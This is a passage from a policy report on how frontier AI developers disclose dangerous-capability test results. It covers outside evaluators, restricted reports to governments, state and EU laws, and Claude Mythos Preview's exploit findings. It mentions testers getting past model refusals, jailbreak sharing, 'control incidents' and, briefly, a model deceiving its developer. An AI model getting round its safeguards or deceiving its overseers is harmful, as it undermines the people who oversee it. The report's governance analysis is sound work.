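An evaluator can supplement a card by publishing its own results. Using a harder version of its Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio found an improvement from OpenAI's o1 to o3 that OpenAI's figures had not shown. SecureBio ran the same questions on both models under the same rules, so its result was easier to interpret than numbers from separate company reports. The security company Irregular developed 23 private challenges with Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5's card and also published its own evaluation of the model's hacking abilities.

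Readers need to check what an outside evaluator tested. Anthropic says in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing was consistent with its determination about the model's ability to speed up AI research, but it does not say this about biology. In its published summary, METR (2026) says that it had ten business days of access, used five tasks and did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's findings are therefore not evidence that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2.

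METR also disclosed that it wrote the first draft of the summary, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final text in the card. Anthropic didn't pay for the evaluation. These arrangements give readers more reassurance than an anonymous endorsement, but less than a report that the company could not edit.

Outside evaluators could also test many developers' models in the same way, which individual companies rarely do. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed five models in May 2024, and the research organisation RAND has tested more than 30 across several studies. But such studies have been less frequent than model releases, and some can't be used to check a particular system card because they didn't name the models they tested. Evaluators may also need a developer's permission to test a model before launch. If an evaluator finds something too hazardous to publish,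 it can still send a restricted report to the developer or a government.

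## Restricted reports to other developers, evaluators and governments

Most restricted reports are voluntary. Developers send them to rival developers, outside evaluators and governments. Some recipients also test the model and send back their findings.

| Recipient | What developers provide | Terms | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other members of the Frontier Model Forum | Information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Members may use it only for safety and security | The kinds of material shared, without numbers |
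| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models, often with weaker safeguards | Voluntary agreements, which allow testing in classified settings | The number of evaluations and, until 2026, some findings |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Models, sometimes before release | Voluntary, so a developer can decline | Some results |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Models to test for knowledge of nuclear weapons | Results may be classified | Often only that testing took place |
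| Private evaluators | Access to a model and some information about it | Agreed case by case | A summary, often in the system card |

### Sharing between competitors

In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about serious risks from their models, including chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak. Threats cover attempts to break into or manipulate a model and clues about who might be behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or attacking computer networks.

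In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum set out nine purposes for which members can use the information they receive, including designing safety tests, improving safeguards and training a model to close known safety gaps. For example, if one company found that a prompting method made its model much better at troubleshooting work with viruses, the others could test their own models for the same ability and block it. They could not use the method to build a better biology assistant for paying customers.

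That last rule would be hard to enforce. An engineer who has learned a better elicitation method can't forget it, and the method may also improve a model's legitimate work. Members therefore have a commercial reason to keep their best methods out of their reports, even when those methods would help others find a dangerous ability.

Competition law also limits what rivals can tell each other. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) argues that sharing sensitive commercial information publicly or with a government shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, but that sharing it privately between competitors may. Companies can reduce the problem by exchanging only what is necessary or by going through a third party, as they do with the Forum. But a useful warning might include facts that a lawyer would remove. For example, if a developer expects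 its next model to be dangerous, other companies would want to know the release date, which can be commercially sensitive.

A year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on biology and cyber security prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

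The update doesn't include how many reports members sent, which companies sent them or what any report led to. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies exchanged hundreds of detailed test results or a few jailbreaks. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category and the usual delay between finding something and sharing it, without giving attackers any real help.

The agreement covers only the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A warning about a dangerous ability would be just as relevant to xAI or DeepSeek if their models had it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring ways to include governments. Each added recipient would make the warnings more useful but also increase the chance of a leak.

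### Testing by CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement standards. CAISI first made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

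NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

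CAISI can therefore learn about a model that the public has never heard of, and compare it with other companies' models.

The public sees little of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

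Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence. Nobody outside government could easily tell which had happened, because there are no new public reports.

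### The classified cyber framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in June, gives the government a larger role in testing models for cyber abilities. Agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government must protect the developer's confidential information. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so developers can decline to take part.

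The White House finalised the framework on 3 August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. More than a month later, the framework still wasn't public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

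The usual reasons for keeping test questions private don't obviously apply to the rest of the framework, such as what developers have agreed to share and what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without such criteria, a hospital or software company that doesn't get early access can't tell whether it was unqualified or lacked the right contacts.

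The Congressional Research Service points to two other weaknesses: important developers may decline to take part, and a government system that holds sensitive details about many models is an attractive target. The Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. Developers have a reason to share less if they expect a frank report to lead to a suspension.

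### A restricted test that produced a public result

A government body can test a restricted model and still publish useful results, as the UK's AISI did in April 2026 with its report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was offering the model only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. In AISI's tests, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts.

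Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Even if the true rate is only 7%, the chance is about 30%. AISI's result is therefore much better evidence that the model can sometimes complete the whole attack than of how often it does so. To judge the danger to a real company, readers would also need to know how the simulated network's defences compared with the company's own.

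An attacker learns little from these numbers beyond confirmation that the model is good at hacking, while everyone else gets a result from an organisation that doesn't sell the model. AISI could produce that result only because it had access to the model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. When a developer declines, AISI doesn't receive the restricted information, and the public misses any report that might have followed.

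### Nuclear tests and promises to notify governments

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for a restricted report. US law treats information about nuclear-weapon design as secret even if somebody works it out without government documents. A developer could therefore break the law by asking its own model for such information or checking the answers, although it is unclear how the law applies to AI. The NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has staff who can legally judge the answers.

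Anthropic began working with the NNSA on such tests in 2024. The agency can tell the company whether there is a problem, but if a dangerous answer is classified, engineers without security clearance may never see it. The work can still produce tools the company can use, and in 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

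Readers of a system card have to trust the company's summary of what the NNSA found. A short public statement from the agency would help, like the ones McCaslin and colleagues propose for other hazardous details.

Some safety frameworks also include promises to tell governments about dangerous models. In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. This trigger was fairly clear because Anthropic had to decide which protections to apply anyway. It left less room for judgement than Google DeepMind's test of whether a model poses a material risk to public safety.

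### A single place to send warnings

A government that receives a worrying report still has to get it to people who can do something about it. A 2024 proposal for Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities would create an office for this. It borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It would work roughly as follows:

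1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder could be the developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder sends the evidence to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably a government office that can legally protect the people who report to it.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of threat.
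4. That agency and other defenders check the finding and respond. They might include other AI companies, cloud providers or companies that make DNA.
5. The defenders get as much time as possible to prepare before the information becomes public.

In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which repeats the test and informs the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security and helps agencies use the model to find and fix the flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model but can do little damage with it.

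The scenario depends on defenders being able to fix the flaws within a year. In the proposal's other scenario, somebody improves a freely available biological design tool until it gives real help with designing pathogens. Governments can then track the technology and gradually develop countermeasures, but they can't take the tool back from everyone who has downloaded it. Early warning is still useful, but it provides much less protection.

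The proposal estimates that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That sum is four-fifths of CAISSI's current budget, so the centre could hardly take on the job without more money.

Parts of the system exist now. Developers, private evaluators and government testers act as finders. CAISSI fills some of the coordinator's role, since the government made its predecessor the main point of contact for industry and CAISSI convenes experts from several agencies. As defenders, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury have cyber responsibilities under the June order, which also establishes a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. But a clearinghouse that coordinates patches may not handle reports that a model can discover such vulnerabilities, and the order has no equivalent for biological threats.

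A newer reporting channel has a different gap, since it can leave out dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should share details of "control incidents" and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an incident counts only if the agent did something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker had told it to do. A model that helped a novice make a virus when asked would therefore not count.

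A mandatory system might catch more, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less voluntarily if doing so triggers legal reporting duties. This is plausible, though also a convenient argument for an industry body. The Forum argues more persuasively that early warning signs often don't qualify as incidents, so governments need a way to hear about them even where the law doesn't require reporting.

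### Warnings before and during training

Governments could prepare sooner if they knew about a model before it was finished. Belfield lists information that developers could share before training starts: the expected dates, the computing power, whether the data includes biological sequences, the predicted abilities, the security measures, and the plans for testing. Testers could then reserve staff for the right weeks, and agencies could prepare for particular kinds of misuse.

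A government could also check several of these items against each other. A model's abilities depend partly on its computing power and data, so the government could question a company that planned an enormous training run but predicted little improvement. After training, the government could compare the prediction with the test results and check whether the company had given outside testers as much time as it promised.

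Developers sometimes discover abilities they didn't predict, so Belfield also wants companies to explain how they will monitor a model during training. A report during training is probably most valuable when an early test gives a surprising result, since the developer can still change its plans.

Some of this information could be public. Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details only to trusted recipients, such as its home government. But competitors could learn about a company's plans and costs from its release dates and computing power, and security details could help a thief steal the model. The extra paperwork should be a smaller problem, because a company that has planned an expensive training run already has most of the information.

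### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can report only what they have the time and access to find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but get little other information. At the second, they get substantial information from the developer and can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the third, they have full access to those internal workings, can train the model further and get comprehensive information about it.

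These differences affect what a negative result means. An evaluator at the first level might ask a dangerous question ten times, get ten poor answers and conclude that the model lacks the ability. Another who could train the model further might find that it had the ability all along. Evaluators who know which tests the developer has run, and how, can also look for gaps instead of repeating work.

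The time evaluators get with a model matters as much as their level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. With so little time, evaluators can run tests they have already built but will struggle to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

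More access also creates new risks. Evaluators could misuse a model whose safeguards they can switch off, or leak the methods they learn for getting past safeguards. Those who work for several companies might accidentally carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and assigning different parts of the work to different people. They would reserve the highest level of access for big jumps in ability, or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

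### Whether the restrictions are worth it

The best evidence that restricted reports work is the DNA-screening case, in which companies patched their software before Microsoft's researchers published the flaw. This worked partly because there were few defenders and they were easy to identify.

Adding recipients makes secrecy harder. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is

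1 − 0.98ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of recipients. With six recipients it is about 11%, and with 50 it is about 64%. The 2% is invented, and some recipients are much more careful than others, but it shows why a sender might give the full report to a handful of experts and a shorter warning to everyone else. A leak also helps attackers more than an ordinary publication would, because they get the hazardous details while most defenders may still know nothing about them.

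Restricted reports put those who don't receive them at a disadvantage, even if nothing leaks. Large developers that receive warnings can fix their models sooner and learn about their rivals' progress, while a small competitor may discover the same problem only after an attack. Similarly, the NSA might know about a dangerous model weeks before allied governments do, even though an attack could happen anywhere.

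The public is least able to check any of this, because it can't see how many warnings the Forum's members have exchanged, what CAISI has found or whether the government has acted on it. The recipients could help by publishing one sentence after each test, stating whether they agree with the developer's threshold decision. Readers of the system card would then know whether somebody with better evidence had reached the same conclusion, and attackers would learn very little. However, as long as the tests are voluntary, a developer that expects them to disagree can refuse to take part.

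## What laws require developers to publish or file

Developers can decline most government testing, but the EU and California already require some of them to disclose the results of their own tests. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028. The EU's regulator receives the fullest account, an almost unredacted report, while the American states mostly require public summaries.

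The EU's AI Act sets the duties in Europe, and a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's rules on dangerous capabilities. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and the AGORA database of AI laws has its full text under *California SB 53* (2025). The other two laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

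| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report results | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| Main document | Model Report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report and annual audit report |
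| When | By the time the model goes on the EU market | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment; the audit report within 30 days of receiving it |
| Who receives it | The AI Office; sometimes the public gets a summary | The public; a state office gets summaries about internal use | As in California | As in California |
| Permitted redactions | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with other laws | As in California | As in California |
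| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### The EU's Model Report

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it. Providers don't have to sign the Code and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

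A provider that signs must explain in its Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must also include every test result that matters for understanding the risks, along with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance.

For each relevant test, the provider includes at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out. Random selection stops a company from choosing only harmless examples, but five is a small number. If 10% of a model's answers were dangerous, the chance that five random samples would include none of them is

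0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

With 30 samples, it would be about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and providers must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed but doesn't have to include the test results, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees them. Providers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and keep detailed records of their tests for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

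The Code requires providers to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to explain what they removed. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

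### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the most extreme case it can restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn or recalled, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding.

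The Commission can also request documents from providers that haven't signed the Code. Article 91 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets it demand the records the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. A provider that doesn't answer, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine.

The AI Office has sent its first requests to more than 30 providers, which Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* describes as a first for enforcement of the Act. The drafters expected at most half as many companies to have to assess systemic risks, so many recipients probably don't owe a Model Report. The AI Office is using its powers, but the requests don't show that it has found any particular capability report inadequate. It still prefers to start with informal discussions,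 which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues".

### California's public summaries

Since 1 January 2026, California has required a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A developer with revenue above $500 million must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can do all this in a system card.

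A smaller developer only has to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without publishing any test results.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The duty to publish therefore doesn't depend on a general release, and it would appear to apply when a developer offers a model only to selected organisations for their own security work, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

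The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a developer doesn't have to report that its model makes human hackers much more effective, even if they could do enormous damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU's Code is broader and includes models that help people carry out serious cyberattacks.

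Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. They give the state some information about models that nobody outside the company can use. But a developer that has built a dangerous model but isn't using it might have nothing to file.

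A developer that redacts a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It also has to keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore learn whether a company withheld something for commercial reasons or for public safety, which the Frontier Model Forum's tiers don't show. However, the requirement only covers text removed from a document, so a developer that writes a vague summary from the start doesn't have to explain what it left out.

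California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. That is a small sum for these companies. In the EU, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

### New York and Illinois

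New York's law is very similar to California's because the state amended it in March 2026 to match more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

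The remaining differences between the New York and California laws could matter. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries about internal use. Developers need its agreement to send them less often than every three months, whereas in California they can choose another reasonable schedule on their own. The New York office can also consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation. If the first transparency reports are vague, it could try to require example tasks or human baselines without waiting for a new law.

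Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's publication and safety-framework rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking.

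The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions and sends the same redacted copy to the state. The law gives officials no general right to the full version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who compares the public documents with the originals. The auditor could catch a developer that misdescribed a test, but a developer that ran a weak test and described it accurately might still pass, because the auditor assesses compliance with the law rather than the quality of the science.

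All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A capability result would rarely count as an incident, because most of the definitions require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the exception covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test. For example, a developer that finds in testing that its model can help design a pathogen has not had an incident under these definitions.

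### One biology result in the EU and California

In the invented study described earlier, a model crossed its developer's threshold. With its help, 39 of 60 novices succeeded, compared with 18 of 60 without it, and testers found a way past its refusals. The developer has signed the EU Code and has $2 billion in revenue. It strengthens the model's safeguards and releases it in Europe and California on the same day.

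| Reader | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | Both success rates, the tasks, the elicitation method, random transcripts, the limits of the safeguards and the reasons for release |
| The public, under the EU Code | If a summary is necessary, a general description of the result and the safeguards |
| The public, under California's law | A summary of the assessment and its result, the role of outside evaluators, and the reasons for any redactions |
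| California's Office of Emergency Services | The same public summary, plus a confidential one if the developer assessed the risks of using the model internally |

The AI Office can use the full counts to calculate that the model raised the success rate by 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 52. It can also read some of the transcripts to see what kind of help the model gave. The method for getting past the model's refusals would probably belong in the report too, because providers have to describe the limitations of their safeguards.

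The public might read only: "In a study with novices, the model exceeded our threshold for biological risk. We have added safeguards." This summarizes an assessment and its result, so it could well satisfy California's law, and it wouldn't help an attacker. But readers couldn't tell whether the study had 12 participants or 120.

If the developer's first draft also described how to get around the model's refusals, the developer could redact that passage and note that it had removed a weakness in the safeguards to protect public safety. If it also redacted the success rates as a trade secret, it would have to give that reason, and critics could ask what the secret was. The developer could avoid that question by leaving the rates out of the draft.

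If the developer kept the model for its own staff, it would not have to publish the transparency report or file the Model Report. California would still receive a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The AI Office might have some advance notice from earlier Model Reports, which describe in general terms how the provider's future models may differ from its current ones.

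### The lapsed federal duty and the White House accord

The US government also required reports for 15 months under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful dual-use models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights and how the models performed in red-team tests. These included tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or could find and exploit software flaws.

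The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The state laws have no such lower threshold and cover only models designed for general use, so they probably don't cover a specialised tool for designing proteins. The order gave the public no right to see the reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

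The federal measures of 2026 are voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord gives nobody a legal right to see test results.

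A binding federal rule could replace some state duties. All three states have a process for accepting compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. Illinois extends this to risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The accord could hardly qualify, since it has no enforceable requirements.

### Whether the duties set a useful minimum

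California's legislature justified SB 53 by finding that not all developers provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting, even though the major ones already published safety frameworks. The 2025 reports support that finding. A large developer that disclosed as little about a new frontier model as Meta did about Llama 4 would probably break California law today, which requires developers to summarise their results as well as mention their tests. CSET makes a similar case for the EU's safety chapter, which it calls a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere.

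Developers also benefit from consistent rules, and the three state laws are nearly identical apart from the audits, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as an emerging patchwork. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard.

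The legal minimum is low, however. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but no rule sets a minimum number of study participants or requires developers to report elicitation.

The penalties may even encourage vagueness. A company risks being punished if a precise claim turns out to be wrong or if it breaks a firm promise in its safety framework, so its lawyers may prefer general descriptions and words like "may". The laws reduce this incentive by protecting reasonable statements made in good faith, but a developer still takes less legal risk by writing less.

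Anthropic's system cards were still book-length nine months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic already published long cards before the law required anything, so we can't infer much from its example about companies that disclose only what they must. Better evidence will come from what those companies publish and whether New York's regulator is willing to ask them for more.

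## When results are disclosed

The timing of a developer's disclosure matters most in two periods. The first is after a model finds a flaw in someone else's software and before the software's maker fixes it, when publishing the details could help attackers. The second is between the end of a model's training and its release, when the developer may know about a dangerous ability that almost nobody else knows about.

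### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the deadline matters because a software maker could otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years without its users knowing. From 2021 until November 2026, the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gave makers 90 days to release a patch. If a maker met the deadline, the team waited until 30 days after the patch to make the flaw public, so that people had time to install the patch. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77.

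Other finders have allowed more time. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them, generally allowed 120 days, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). In 2022 it cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left by a faulty patch. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended because the company expected its models to find complex flaws that would take longer to fix. This is considerate to the people who maintain the software, but it puts little pressure on a maker that ignores a report. OpenAI does reserve the right to publish when that is in the public interest.

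Every day of delay gives somebody else a chance to find the same flaw. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that this happens within a year, and that the risk is the same every day. The chance that it happens during a 90-day delay is

1 − 0.5^(90/365) ≈ 16%.

With a 30-day delay, the chance of rediscovery is about 6%. The chance of an attack is lower, because the other finder might be an honest researcher. But if better AI models raised the yearly chance of rediscovery to 90%, the chance would be 43% over a 90-day delay and about 17% over a 30-day delay, making a 30-day deadline roughly as risky as a 90-day deadline used to be.

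A finder can also announce a flaw's existence long before publishing the details. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, described a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the affected product and gives the date when the deadline expires. This helps companies that build the product into their own devices, since they know to expect a patch. Willis argues that it doesn't help attackers, because the team releases no technical details. That seems right for a product as large as an operating system, which everyone assumes has undiscovered flaws. For a small program, an attacker might learn more from the announcement.

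### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to apply this system to thousands of flaws at once. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release generally, and published a 244-page system card for it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a system card for a model without selling access to it.

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million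 to open-source security groups.

In a separate technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's security researchers reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described several that had already been patched, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the researchers withheld the details of those. They promised to publish the withheld documents mentioned in the post within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

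Anthropic also published results about the model itself. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. The test environment lacked some of Firefox's usual defences, so this doesn't mean the model could have attacked 181 ordinary users. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks had worried them more than its ability to find flaws.

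Anthropic therefore disclosed the capability result immediately and delayed the details of the flaws. This was sensible because the result let software makers, including those outside Project Glasswing, prepare for a flood of reports, and knowing the figure of 181 doesn't help an attacker break into anything. The announcement did reveal to rival developers and hostile governments that such a model was possible, which is an idea hazard. But Anthropic expected similar models soon, and if it was right, staying silent would have kept that secret only briefly.

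The partners' findings stayed private for longer. According to Tech Brew, partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic loosened in May so that organisations could share important information more widely. By then, Palo Alto Networks and the Firefox developer Mozilla had publicly credited the model with finding flaws in their software (Quartz, 2026).

### What happened to the reported flaws

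Anthropic (2026) keeps a disclosure dashboard that tracks flaws its models, including Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects.
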